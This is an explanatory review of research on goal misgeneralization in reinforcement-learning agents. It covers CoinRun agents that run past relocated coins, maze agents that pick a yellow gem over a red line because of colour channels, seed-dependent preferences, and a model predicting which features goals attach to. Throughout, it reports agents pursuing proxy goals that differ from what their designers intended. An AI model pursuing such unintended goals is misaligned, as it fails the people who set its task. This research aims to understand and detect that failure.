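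Before these experiments, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, had examined what a CoinRun agent detects. They trained a network on the original version of the game, again without memory, until it failed only about one level in 200. They then recorded the activity of an intermediate layer on a few thousand screens and used a statistical method to reduce it to a small number of recurring patterns, or features. They labelled each feature by looking at the patches of screen that activated it most. One feature detected coins, and others detected long left-facing walls, short left-facing walls, buzzsaws and the edges of platforms.

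The coin feature made understandable mistakes. At one point, the critic's estimate of success jumped from 95% to 98% for a single time step because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background was next to a wall and the network mistook it for a coin. "Mistook" is a fair description because a signal that normally accompanied coins appeared without one and raised the estimate. The error was too brief to affect what the agent did.

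The same feature also responded to a white square in the top left corner of the screen, which this version of the game displays when the character is moving right at full speed. This is probably not evidence of a direct link between coins and rightward movement, because the layer applies the same small pattern detectors everywhere in the image. Later layers can take account of position, so a detector can serve one purpose in the corner and another elsewhere.

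Hilton and colleagues also explained why credit for success need not go to the coin at all. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. Suppose that the critic's estimate ought to rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view. If the coin adds c points and the wall adds w, training requires only that

$$c + w = 2$$

The network could give 1 point each to the coin and the wall, 3 to the coin and −1 to the wall, or 0 to the coin and 2 to the wall. All of these produce the same forecast in training. When a coin appears in mid-level with no end wall in view, the forecast rises by c, the coin's points, which could be 1, 3 or 0. Hilton and colleagues offered the sum as a toy example to explain why some of their attributions had an unexpected sign, but it also describes what Langosco and colleagues later found, with nearly all the credit going to the wall.

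One could test the coin feature's role by removing it. Hilton and colleagues removed the features for buzzsaws and for enemies moving left by editing the network's weights so that later layers no longer received them. After the buzzsaw edit, the agent failed 12.76% of levels by hitting a buzzsaw, up from 0.37%, while its other failures hardly changed. But when the researchers left the network unedited and made the buzzsaws invisible, it failed 32.20% of levels that way. The network evidently had other ways of detecting buzzsaws, and it may also have had ways of detecting coins besides the labelled feature.

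The network that Hilton and colleagues had published had a feature that responded to the coin, and in ordinary levels its forecast of success rose when the coin appeared. When jbkjr and Langosco ran it in levels where the coin had been moved, it still behaved no better than the others. It didn't turn towards the coin, and unless it bumped into the coin by accident, it ran past it to the end of the level.

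### Bottom or top

jbkjr and Langosco then applied the tools from *Understanding RL Vision* to the levels with moved coins. The coin generally no longer made a positive contribution to the critic's estimate. When they extracted features afresh from these levels, coins were scattered over several of them, some of which combined coins with buzzsaws or with coloured ground, and no feature seemed to detect coins independently of their surroundings. They called the results somewhat inconclusive. In one episode that they followed from start to finish, the estimate may have reacted to the coin, but it rose far more when the character was about to reach the right-hand wall.

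It is not surprising that coin detection depends on context. In training, the coin was always near the end wall and ahead of the character, who stays in the centre of the screen. Coins therefore never appeared in the left half of the image, which is where a moved coin ends up once the agent has run past it.

Hilton, commenting on the post, pointed to several weaknesses in the analysis. The test levels came from a slightly different version of the game, without the squares that display the character's speed, so they differed more from the published network's training levels than jbkjr and Langosco had realised. The two had also used the new levels both to choose which features to examine and to measure how much those features contributed. A coin feature might still have contributed, but too little to be chosen. The patches that activate a feature most strongly can also mislead, because a feature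 that gives coins only a little weight may still have coins in most of those patches.

His question about the "bottom" and the "top" of the network, whether the coin signal was weaker in the new place or merely counted for less, bears directly on the choice between misperceiving and wanting. The attribution method in *Understanding RL Vision* shows why the reported result cannot answer it. If a is the vector of activity in the layer and F turns that activity into the critic's estimate, the contribution of feature i is

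$$c_i = a_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i}(\alpha a)\,d\alpha$$

The first factor, a_i, is the feature's activity. The integral is the estimate's average sensitivity to the feature as the whole layer's activity rises from zero to its actual level. A contribution near zero can come from a weak signal or from a strong one that the later layers don't use. The scores of agents A and B are ambiguous in the same way, because each is also a product of two factors.

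For the coin feature, however, a researcher could measure both factors by showing the network the same coin beside the end wall and in mid-level, and comparing the activity and the sensitivity separately. Hilton suggested a check of this kind. The attribution maps that Langosco and colleagues published a year later do not separate the two factors, because they trace the estimate back to the pixels and so combine them again.

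Even a clear measurement could be interpreted in more than one way. Suppose the coin feature were fully active when the coin was in the middle of a level, but a later layer passed the signal on only when a wall was present. One could say that the network detected the coin but gave it no weight, or that the later layer was part of a detector for "coin at the end of a level" and that this detector was correctly inactive. Both interpretations concern only the critic. The actor has its own branch, so a feature that raises the critic's forecast may not influence which direction the agent runs.

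### Getting the coin out of ambiguous levels

Training the agent on additional levels with moved coins works, but the designer has to know that the coin's position matters and be able to reward the agent for reaching the coin. Armstrong and colleagues tried to avoid the need for new rewards with an algorithm called ACE. It is meant to perform what they call concept extrapolation, which involves taking a concept from training and searching for different ways it could extend to new situations.

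Their agent first learned in ordinary levels, where it could record which situations had brought a reward. It then explored 50 levels with moved coins, mostly by moving right, and saved images from the first 50 time steps of each without receiving any reward. From the two sets of images, ACE constructed two candidate reward functions that both fitted the original levels, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A "prudent" agent pursued the average of the two. In another version, a person looked at one typical high-scoring image for each candidate and chose the correct one, which supplied a single bit of information. The agent then trained on the chosen candidate for 100,000 further time steps.

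Armstrong and colleagues tested each agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. The ordinary agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, the prudent agent in 65.42%, and the ACE agent with the human choice in 71.70%. They call the last result a more than fourfold improvement because they measure from the 55.50% achieved by the run-right program, which the ordinary agent beat by 3.63 points and the ACE agent by 16.20. The gain is more modest when measured against a perfect score, since the ACE agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels. The paper also describes an episode in which the ACE agent turned back for a coin it had jumped over, while the ordinary agent stayed at the wall. This behaviour is better evidence of a changed goal than the percentages are.

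The paper's claim to have solved CoinRun is stronger than its evidence. ACE's developers made the measurements themselves, and no other group appears to have repeated the experiment. ACE is proprietary, which makes an outside check difficult.

If the figures hold, they are also relevant to whether the ordinary agent failed because it lacked capability. Its training took 200 million time steps, and the ACE agent's additional training took one two-thousandth of that. By Shah and colleagues' standard of quick tuning, this suggests that an agent trained on fixed coins already has much of the capability it needs to fetch moved ones. But the new reward function had its own ability to recognise a coin, so the quick improvement does not show that the policy could recognise one beforehand.

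In *CoinRun*, exploration provides the images that distinguish the coin from its location. The adversary used by Abdel Sadek and colleagues also seeks out levels that do this, but it needs the true reward in those levels. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) takes another approach to CoinRun, letting the agent ask a supervisor for help during the test. Several measures of the agent's uncertainty trigger these requests, and the researchers compare its performance with how often it asks. This approach relies on a misplaced coin making the agent uncertain, but an agent that runs right whether or not it can see a coin may be quite sure of its next action as it passes one.

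### A direction is not an object

Langosco and colleagues remark that the agent might not recognise the moved coin. This suggests a failed search, and the whole experiment can be described as one. Suppose that the agent wants coins, expects them to be on the right, and can recognise one only beside an end wall. It would run past a coin in the middle of the level. If it then reached a wall it could pass through and found no coin there, it would keep going, because it would expect the coin to be further on.

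The agent's path is consistent with wanting the coin and expecting it to lie to the right, but it gives no reason to mention the coin in particular. An agent that wanted a cherry and expected cherries to lie to the right would take the same path. So would an agent that wanted nothing and had only learned to run right and jump over obstacles. In the yellow ball case, the claim that Agent A wanted keys could be tested, because a report about the ball's shape could send A to the red key. A similar test for the CoinRun agent would be whether a clearer sign of the coin made it turn round. Nobody has reported this happening with an agent trained only on coins in a fixed position.

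jbkjr and Langosco described "move right" as a proxy in the agent's actions, in contrast to proxies such as colour that lie in what it sees. An agent needs a detector to find yellow things, but it needs none to find the right, because moving right is one of the actions available to it at every step. If that is what the actor learned, the agent has misgeneralized its goal without misidentifying a target. It did not take the wall for a coin, since it ran through the wall when it could, and there was nothing else at the end of the level for it to have mistaken. If the actor was instead heading for a place, such as the furthest point it could reach, one might say that it had the wrong idea of where the coin was. That would still not be an error about what any object was. The critic did make an error of that kind when it took a yellow-brown patch of background for a coin, but the critic does not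 choose where the agent goes.

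## The yellow gem and the red line

The CoinRun agent could miss its target by moving right without looking for anything. Langosco and colleagues also ran a maze experiment in which the target's direction varied and the agent had to choose between two visible objects. They trained the agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random. In each test maze, they replaced the yellow line with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, also placed at random. Apart from occasional episodes in which it got stuck in a corner, the agent went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102).

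*Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the paper, reported the same tendency with other shapes. An agent trained on a yellow gem passed over a red gem and went to a yellow star. Koch and colleagues call this type of failure "observation ambiguity", because several visible features identify the target in training but no longer appear together in the test.

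### A failure only if lines were meant

In CoinRun, the coin is still in the level when the agent runs past it, so it is clear what the agent should have done. In the test maze, the target is missing. Training rewarded the agent for reaching a yellow line, but the maze offers only a yellow gem and a red line. Whether the agent was right to choose the gem depends on whether the designer wanted yellow things or lines. If the designer wanted only yellow lines, neither object was a correct choice.

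Langosco and colleagues call the result goal misgeneralization only if the designer meant the agent to seek lines. In the 2021 version, they similarly call choosing the star undesirable if the agent was supposed to collect gems. Their formal definition requires the agent to earn a low reward, and in this maze the reward can't be called low until someone decides which object should earn it.

The training reward favoured neither colour nor shape, so an inductive bias towards colour, the simpler feature, could explain the agent's choice. But the choice also depended on how the program drew the maze.

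### Lines that the agent could not see

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) tried to reproduce the result with the original code. The mazes ranged from 3 × 3 to 25 × 25 squares. The program drew each maze at 512 × 512 pixels, then shrank it to 64 × 64 before passing it to the agent. At that size, a square in the largest mazes is two or three pixels wide, and a thin diagonal line can disappear.

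In a sample of 100 levels, the line was invisible to the agent about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time. When an object was visible, it was only one to four coloured pixels. A single pixel has a colour but no recognisable shape, so even when the agent could see both objects, it sometimes had little besides colour to tell them apart by. The original pictures had smaller flaws too. The gem and the line were slightly different yellows, and the red line had a few yellow pixels on it.

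We can roughly estimate how much of the 89% invisibility could explain by assuming that the line and the gem disappear independently, and that an agent that can see neither eventually bumps into one of them at random. This ignores accidental contact with one object on the way to the other. An agent with no preference would then take the gem in about 65% of levels, because the gem would often be the only object in view. An agent that pursued only yellow things would take it in about 90%. This suggests that the agent did respond to colour when it could see both objects, but that the test exaggerated its preference.

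In the levels where the line disappeared, we can't tell from the agent's choice whether its goal was to reach lines. Even an agent with only that goal would have had no reason to head for the line's location. Unlike a change of contrast, the shrinking left the walls visible, so the agent's failure to see the line looked like a preference.

The line must also have been invisible in many of the training levels, but the agent still had to reach it to earn its reward. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that the agent may have learned both to approach yellow lines and to search when it couldn't see one, for example by following the left-hand wall.

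### A smaller maze and two measurements

To remove these problems, Ramanauskas and Şimşek made every maze 5 × 5 and redrew the lines and gems in pure colours, so that a yellow line and a yellow gem were exactly the same shade. They removed dead ends, where one object can block the only path to the other, and ended each episode when the agent touched either object. Training an agent now took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, which let them train more than 1,000 agents and test them in over 10 million episodes. The first agent they trained to find a yellow line still preferred a yellow gem to a red line.

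Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured preference and capability separately. An agent's preference for an object was the share of test episodes in which it reached that object first. They measured capability by the average length of an episode. A trained agent took about 4 steps to reach an object, while one that moved at random took about 96. The average can mislead if an agent does well in most mazes and gets stuck in the rest, but they found that this was rare.

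Even an agent with a complete preference for one object will sometimes walk over the other by accident. To find out how often, the researchers placed an invisible object in the maze along with a yellow line. The agent stepped on the invisible object about 20% of the time on its way to the line, so they took 80% as the score for a full preference.

An agent that cannot see the second object would score at that baseline, and so would one that sees it but is indifferent to it. A score well above 80% is more informative, because an agent must detect an object to avoid it more often than chance. A score near 50% could come from an agent that takes whichever object is nearer or from one that can find neither, but episode length distinguishes the two.

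### Red plus green makes yellow

The agent receives each picture as three grids of numbers, called colour channels, one each for red, green and blue. Each number runs from 0 (dark) to 255 (bright). Yellow has no channel of its own. The pure colours that Ramanauskas and Şimşek used have the following pixel values.

| Colour | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 255 | 255 | 0 |
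| Red | 255 | 0 | 0 |
| Green | 0 | 255 | 0 |
| Blue | 0 | 0 | 255 |
| White | 255 | 255 | 255 |
| Black | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On a black background, a yellow line is equally bright in the red and green channels, so an agent can find it using either one. If the agent uses only green, it cannot see a red line, which has a value of 0 in that channel, like the background. The yellow gem has a value of 255, so it is the only object the agent can see.

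The first layer of such a network computes weighted sums of the three channels. With brightness scaled to run from 0 to 1, a simplified detector might produce the signal

$$s = w_R\,r + w_G\,g + w_B\,b$$

where r, g and b are the brightness of an object in each channel and the w's are learned weights. For a yellow line, r and g are 1 and b is 0, so the signal is w_R + w_G. If training requires this signal to equal 1, the weights could be 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or a half each. All three detectors respond identically to yellow. Their responses to a red line, however, are 1, 0 and a half, and their responses to a green line are 0, 1 and a half. Hilton and colleagues' sum for the coin and the wall in CoinRun left the division of credit open in the same way.

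The sum doesn't measure shape, but the channel an agent uses can determine whether shape affects its choice. Suppose an agent uses the green channel and prefers lines to gems when it can see both. In a maze with a red line and a yellow gem, it sees only the gem and goes to it, and an observer would say that it follows colour. If the line is green instead, both objects are equally bright in the green channel, so the agent goes to the line with the same detector and the same preference, and the observer would say that it follows shape.

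### The red, green and blue lines

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to find a yellow line in mazes with textured backgrounds and tested each on the same 1,000 new levels. When the choice was between a red line and a yellow gem, most agents strongly preferred the gem and reached it quickly, although several had no preference. When the line was green, many preferred it, while others still preferred the gem. When the line was blue, the agents went for the gem, but some became less capable.

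An agent that simply wanted yellow things would have treated the red and green lines alike, since neither is yellow. The channel account explains why many agents did not. The green line was visible to agents that used the green channel but not to those that used the red channel. The account also predicts a similar split for the red line, but most agents chose the gem over it.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek attributed this difference to the background textures, which differ in brightness across the three channels and can make an object stand out more in one channel than in another. When they trained 100 new agents on a plain black background, the results for the red and green lines became much more alike. In a further experiment with grey backgrounds, the difference also disappeared, though the agents lost more of their capability. The strong preference for the gem over the red line therefore depended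 partly on the background textures.

Some agents became less capable when the line was blue, which is a further clue. A blue line on black is invisible in both the red and green channels, so the gem should be the only thing the agent can see. An agent whose goal was anything yellow would go straight to it. Some agents may have struggled because their detectors responded weakly to anything that was not a line.

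Ramanauskas and Şimşek then tested the channel account more directly by giving the black-background agents a choice between a red line and a green line of the same shape, so that a preference would indicate which channel an agent relied on. The agents were split roughly evenly between the two colours, and many had no strong preference, which suggests that they used both channels. Agents that preferred the red line, but not those that preferred the green, were somewhat less capable. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspect that the colours of the maze walls or of the mouse that represents the agent may be responsible.

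If an agent ignores the red line because it relies on the green channel, it should prefer both a green line and a yellow gem to a red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek used each agent's preference for the green line over the red one to predict its preference for the yellow gem over the red line. A linear regression gave an R² of 0.56, so the first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second. They considered the relationship reasonably strong but weaker than they had expected.

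Little of the remaining variation can come from having too few test levels, because with 1,000 levels per agent the standard error of each preference is at most about 1.6 percentage points. A better explanation may be that the red-versus-green test does not measure sensitivity to shape. The red line and the yellow gem are equally bright in the red channel, so an agent that uses that channel chooses between them based on how sensitive it is to shape. Two agents could therefore rely on red to the same extent and still differ in how often they choose the gem.

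The regression supports the claim that many agents that seem to prefer yellow are responding to one colour channel. Ramanauskas and Şimşek go further and conclude that the apparent preference for colour or shape comes from an arbitrary choice of channel. That explains why an agent's preference can reverse when the line changes colour, but not why an agent would prefer a green line to a yellow gem that is just as bright in the green channel. Something about the line's form must be influencing that preference.

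### The same training with a different seed

The agents in each group of 100 differed only in their random seed, a number that determined the network's initial weights and the levels the agent met in training. All the agents learned to reach the yellow line, but their preferences ranged from the green line to the yellow gem when both were present. Langosco and colleagues had found a consistent preference for the gem across seeds. This largely held for a red line on textured backgrounds, but a test with a green line would have exposed differences between the agents.

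Researchers had already found such differences in image classifiers. In *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017) borrowed a test from research on how children learn words. They showed a network a picture of an object along with two others, one matching it in shape and the other in colour, and recorded which of the two the network treated as the same kind of thing. Across 15 networks that differed only in their seed, the average share of shape matches was 0.628, with a standard deviation of 0.049. The networks were almost equally accurate at ordinary classification, and their accuracy did not predict how often they chose the shape match. This share also fluctuated within a single network during training.

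Those classifiers leaned towards shape, and so did the maze agents that Brown and Young (2026) later trained in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. The preference for colour in the gem experiment therefore does not hold for neural networks in general.

To look for rarer variations, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to find a white line on a black background. White is bright in all three channels, which gives an agent more ways to detect it. They tested every agent on 11 pairs of objects and recorded its preference and capability for each pair. Only Agent-439, named after its seed, strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable.

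Ramanauskas and Şimşek say such outliers occur on a scale of 1 in 500. A single case cannot fix the rate so precisely, because finding one such agent among 512 would not be surprising if the true rate were anywhere between about 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 90. Whatever the rate, such an agent is hard to detect. This one had learned its training task, and only the choice between a white gem and a yellow line revealed that it was unusual. They warn that an explanation of one trained model may not hold for another that differs only in its seed.

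### Passing over a line or failing to see it

An agent that ignores a red line in favour of a yellow gem may be unable to see the line, or it may see the line and prefer the gem. One way to find out is to remove the gem. If the agent then goes to the red line, it must be able to detect the line. If it wanders as though the maze were empty, it may be unable to see the line or may see it but have no interest in it.

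Agent-1278 and Agent-410, two of the 512 agents, both had a very strong preference for blue lines. In mazes with a red line and a green line but no blue one, Agent-1278 lost its capability, as one would expect if it relied on the blue channel, where both of those lines have a value of 0. Agent-410 performed well in the same mazes, so it could evidently detect at least one of the other colours, and its preference for blue was not simply an inability to detect other colours.

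Other cases are ambiguous. Agent-56 and Agent-3824 were trained on a white line but did not prefer it to a yellow one. White and yellow differ only in the blue channel, which these agents seemed to ignore. As with the coin signal in CoinRun, the blue values may be lost early in the network, or they may reach later layers that don't use them.

Agent-439's preference for the white gem also has two possible explanations, and that one choice does not show which is right. Its goal may depend more on whiteness than on shape, or the agent may rely on the blue channel, where the gem is bright and the yellow line is invisible.

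Neither of the simple accounts fits Agent-8894. It had trained on a yellow line against black, and it preferred a green line to a red line and a red line to a yellow gem. (The main text and the appendix place it in opposite corners of the same chart, but they agree on this order.) Its preference for green over red suggests that it relied on the green channel, but with that channel alone it could not have detected the red line and would have gone to the gem. It also cannot have been seeking yellow, since it ranked the only yellow object last. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that it had learned both shape and colour, and that it preferred green but its preference for lines was stronger. In the simplified detector, a somewhat larger weight on green than on red, combined with a strong sensitivity to shape, would produce this order.

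The most puzzling result came from 100 agents trained on a red line against black. Red is bright in only one channel, so these agents could detect the line only through that channel, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected no goal misgeneralization. They then offered the agents a yellow line and a red gem. In the red channel, the yellow line looks exactly like the red line from training, so an agent that used only that channel and had any sensitivity to shape should have chosen it. About half of the agents pursued the red gem instead. Ramanauskas and Şimşek say they cannot explain this.

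The agents that chose the red gem may have been responding to the green in the yellow line. In other tests, agents from the same group preferred a red line to a green or blue one more than 80% of the time. An agent that could not see the other line would be expected to score lower, so some of them apparently detected it and avoided it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that these agents may have perceived green and blue lines as walls. If so, the green in a yellow line might have made it look partly like a wall too. One could check whether the agents that chose the gem were the same ones that avoided green lines.

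Lines looking like walls would not explain the behavior of Agent-1983, which had also trained on the red line. It slightly preferred a blue line to a red gem, and given a choice between a blue line and a green one, it capably pursued the blue one. Its training had never rewarded it for approaching anything blue, and a blue line is invisible in the color channel it should have learned to use to find its target.

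## Coloured shapes: predicting which feature the goal attaches to

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained hundreds of agents on the same task, varying only the seed. Brown and Young instead trained agents to seek different coloured shapes, in most cases one after another, and then tried to predict from each agent's training history which other objects it would go to.

### Twelve objects and 276 choices

The mazes are grids of 8 × 8 squares, and each square has a one-in-five chance of being a black wall. The agent receives the whole maze as an image, with each square 16 pixels wide. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal object and loses 0.1 for each step that doesn't reach it, and the episode stops after 200 steps. The goals come in three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring), which makes 12 objects.

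Brown and Young first trained one agent on each object. They then trained copies of each agent a second time, on each of the eight red or black objects. This produced 96 two-stage agents, making 108 agents in all, including the first set. For a later analysis, they added 190 agents whose training included a distractor, a second object that gave no reward, bringing the total to 298.

Each test maze contained two objects. Brown and Young added a new colour, green, and two new shapes, a filled circle and a hollow diamond, so there were 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Every agent played 100 episodes with every pair, and the researchers recorded how often it reached each object first and how often it reached neither.

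### Orderly preferences

Nothing in training required an agent to rank a green ring against a black plus, so the choices could have been erratic. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, with the Elo system used to rate chess players. In this system, the probability of choosing one object over another depends only on the difference between their scores. If an agent prefers A to B at odds of 3 to 1 and B to C at 2 to 1, for example, it should prefer A to C at 6 to 1. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

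This makes the agents seem to have stable wants, but a detector that scored each object's resemblance to the training goal would produce equally consistent choices.

On average, shape influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. The cross had the strongest effect, and black, the colour of the walls, had the weakest. But this varied between agents. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, while an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and had only a weak preference for diamonds.

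Early goals also persisted. One agent learned first to seek a blue diamond, then to seek a red cross. After the second stage, it still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, although neither feature had brought it any reward since the first stage.

When the two goals shared a feature, the shared feature blocked learning about the new one. An agent that moved from a red diamond to a red cross came to value red more, but it valued crosses far less than an agent trained only on a red cross. Psychologists know a similar effect from animal conditioning. The training curves suggest that this happens because an agent already pursuing a feature of the new goal has little left to learn. Performance usually dropped when the goal changed, but in some cases it did not.

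### An object's value as a sum of weights

Brown and Young built a model of these effects, which they call latent policy gradients. It describes an object by a list φ of ten numbers, one for each colour and shape, with a 1 for each feature the object has and a 0 for the rest. The object's value is

$$V(\phi)=\phi\cdot S w$$

Here w is a list of ten numbers that change during training. The saliency matrix, S, is a fixed 10 × 10 table that is the same for every agent. Multiplying S by w gives a weight for each feature, and the value of a red cross is the weight of red plus the weight of cross. If an object of value V is the only one present, the agent reaches it with probability e^V/(1 + e^V).

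The model simulates training by adjusting w to make the agent reach its goal more often. A parameter τ represents how imperfectly agents pursue their goals, and the adjustment stops when the goal's value reaches 1/τ. The result is approximately

$$w_{\text{new}}=w_{\text{old}}+\frac{1/\tau-\phi\cdot S w_{\text{old}}}{\lVert S^{T}\phi\rVert^{2}}\,S^{T}\phi$$

The numerator is how far the goal's current value falls short of 1/τ. The settings of w that give the goal a value of 1/τ form a hyperplane, the equivalent of a flat surface in ten dimensions. The formula moves w to the nearest point on it, which is called a projection. A second stage of training projects w again, starting from where the first stage left it.

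With only two features, red and cross, the hyperplane is a line. Let the saliency of red be 1 and that of cross be 2, with no interaction between them, and let 1/τ be 1. If w = (r, c), the value of a red cross is r + 2c, which training has to bring to 1. If w starts at zero, the nearest point on the line is r = 0.2 and c = 0.4, so red contributes 0.2 to the value and cross contributes 0.8. Cross has twice the saliency of red but contributes four times as much, because saliency affects both how far c moves and how much each unit of c adds to the value.

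Suppose that earlier training on another red object has already made red worth 0.6. The red cross then starts at 0.6, which is 0.4 short of 1. Training divides this 0.4 between red and cross in the same ratio of one to four, which leaves red at 0.68 and cross at 0.32. The agent learns to seek red crosses as well as it would have without the earlier training, but cross is worth less than half as much.

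Brown and Young fitted S, τ and a common starting value to the choices of their agents, 57 numbers altogether. Using their S and τ, and starting every value at zero for simplicity, the formula gives these weights:

| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.47 | 0.97 | −0.05 |
| Red diamond | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.63 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.60 |

The weights reproduce the dominance of cross, the persistence of diamond and the blocking of cross by red. They fit the agent trained on a red diamond less well. Including Brown and Young's fitted starting value, which is slightly below zero, makes red and diamond about equal, whereas the real agent strongly preferred red.

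Brown and Young measured the model's overall accuracy by comparing the predicted frequencies of the three outcomes with the observed ones, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match. The model scored 0.151 and uniform guessing scored 0.368. A version that used only the last stage of training scored 0.204, so earlier goals clearly matter. A version that ignored the order of the stages scored 0.153, so the order matters much less than which goals an agent has had. In the most demanding test, they fitted the model only to agents with one stage of training and used it to predict the outcomes for agents with two. It scored 0.185, against 0.378 for guessing.

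### Feature confusion

The table also gives cross a weight of −0.20 after training on a red diamond, although that agent had never encountered a cross. Brown and Young call it feature confusion when training on one feature raises or lowers the value of another. In the model, the size of the effect depends on the matrix SSᵀ, which they interpret as measuring how similar two objects are for this kind of network.

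Its entries differ from what a person would expect. A filled diamond has a similarity of 1.28 to a filled circle but 0.00 to a hollow diamond, which has the same outline. The hollow diamond is most similar to the ring, at 0.73. The network seems to group these shapes more by whether they are filled than by their outline.

The mathematics doesn't cleanly separate how objects look to the network from what a particular agent has learned to want. S seems to describe the first and w the second, partly because S is the same for all the agents, whatever they were trained to seek. But an agent's choices determine only the product Sw, much as they determine only the combination of detector and preference. Knowing the training history narrows the possible values of S and w, but Brown and Young still had to restrict the form of S because rotated versions of it would have fitted equally well. In the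 real network, training can change all 4.8 million parameters, including those in the layers that process the image.

The size of the confusion also doesn't show whether the error is one of perception or of goal. In the same simplified calculation, an agent trained on a red diamond gives circle a weight of 0.26, about 40% of the weight it gives diamond. As with agents A and B, that could reflect uncertainty about what a circle is or a milder liking for circles. The similarity of cross and ring is −1.46, so training on crosses gives rings a negative weight and makes them less attractive, though no agent had lost anything by touching one. One could call this a dislike of rings, or say that the cross detector counts an empty centre as evidence against a cross.

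In the model, training with a distractor lowers the weights of the distractor's features in proportion to how often the agent would go to it. If the goal and the distractor are both red, much of the change to the weight for red cancels out and the credit goes to shape. When fitted only to agents trained without distractors, the model predicted the agents trained with them about as well as it fitted the whole set (0.154). So the weights respond to contrasts in training, but an agent that stops going to circles may have become better at recognising its target or may no longer have circles as a goal. Looking inside the network may not clearly separate these two explanations, since the forum post *how does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* reports no channels specialised for particular targets in another maze agent.

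### Which cues networks pick up first

Image classification researchers have studied the same competition between cues for longer. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, built training sets in which several features predicted the correct label equally well. In one set, colour, size, shape and orientation always varied together, so a network could learn to classify by any of them. When tested on images where these features no longer varied together, three very different kinds of network all classified by colour almost exclusively. When the researchers left colour out of the set, the networks classified by size instead.

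They explained the ranking by how complicated each cue is. In one family of networks, the smallest that could learn the training labels had about 1,200 parameters for colour, 4,600 for size and 17,600 for shape. For orientation, even 273,000 were not enough. They argued that many more settings of a network's weights produce a simple rule than a complicated one, so training is more likely to learn the simple one. The parameter counts are a rough substitute for a theoretical measure of complexity that nobody can compute, and they cover only four cues, but their ranking closely matches the networks' preferences.

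A 2022 forum post, *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, applied the same idea to goals, suggesting that the CoinRun agent learned to go to the end of the level because that goal takes fewer parameters to specify than going there and also picking up the coin. A commenter replied that the order in which a network learns things may matter more. Brown and Young's blocking effect supports the commenter where two goals share a feature, since the network keeps relying on whichever feature it learned first.

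Newer image experiments also show that early training can override a network's usual preference. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026), small networks learned to classify shapes whose textures usually matched them. When shape and texture conflicted after ordinary training, one convolutional network (a design that applies the same pattern detectors across the whole image) classified by texture 88% of the time and got the shape right 6% of the time. When the same kind of network first trained on images with random textures, it classified by texture 10% of the time and got the shape right 81% of the time.

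How strongly a cue stands out in the data matters too. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguished a feature's predictivity from its availability, which is roughly how easily a network can extract it, and found that networks can rely on the more available feature even when it is less predictive. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) attributed a shortcut's early advantage to variance. In its images of handwritten digits, most of them coloured red or green according to their label, colour accounted for most of the variation between images, and networks learned it first. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut became more available as its correlation with the correct label increased, so availability is not a fixed property of a feature.

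A well-known claim about image networks is that they classify objects by texture, whereas people use shape. It comes from an experiment in which Geirhos and colleagues combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as an aeroplane with the texture of a clock. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, typically classifies 70–80% of such images by texture.

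In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) objected that the texture in these images also fills the background, which gives it an unfair advantage. *Visual Anagrams* supports this objection, because removing the background texture changed the networks' scores while leaving the shape intact. Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time. A conventionally trained ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they cut each image into small patches and shuffled them, which destroys local shape. People kept 76% after the same shuffling, and a ResNet-50 with a more modern training recipe kept 62%.

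*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) still reports a strong preference for texture in standard networks, and a shift towards shape in networks trained with guidance from language. But it relies partly on images with conflicting shape and texture, so some of the same objections may apply. The ranking of features also changes with the subject matter. Burgert and colleagues found that networks for medical images relied most on colour, while those for satellite and aerial images relied more on texture. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) argues that even the texture bias depends on using pictures of objects. It found that where texture defines the categories, networks relied on coarse patterns although finer detail was more predictive.

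### Why shape won in these mazes

Brown and Young attribute the strength of shape to the inductive bias of convolutional networks, citing Ritter and colleagues' work on image classifiers. That can't be the whole explanation, because one of the three networks that Scimeca and colleagues tested was convolutional and still preferred colour.

The way the mazes present shapes probably matters more. Scimeca and colleagues used images in which shapes appear at many sizes, angles and positions, so a network must learn what all those versions have in common. In Brown and Young's mazes, every cross has the same size and angle and exactly fills a square 16 pixels wide. The network's filters move across the image in steps that divide evenly into 16 pixels, so a cross produces nearly the same response in any square. Recognising a cross may take little more than matching a single fixed pattern, which would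 make shape almost as simple a cue as colour.

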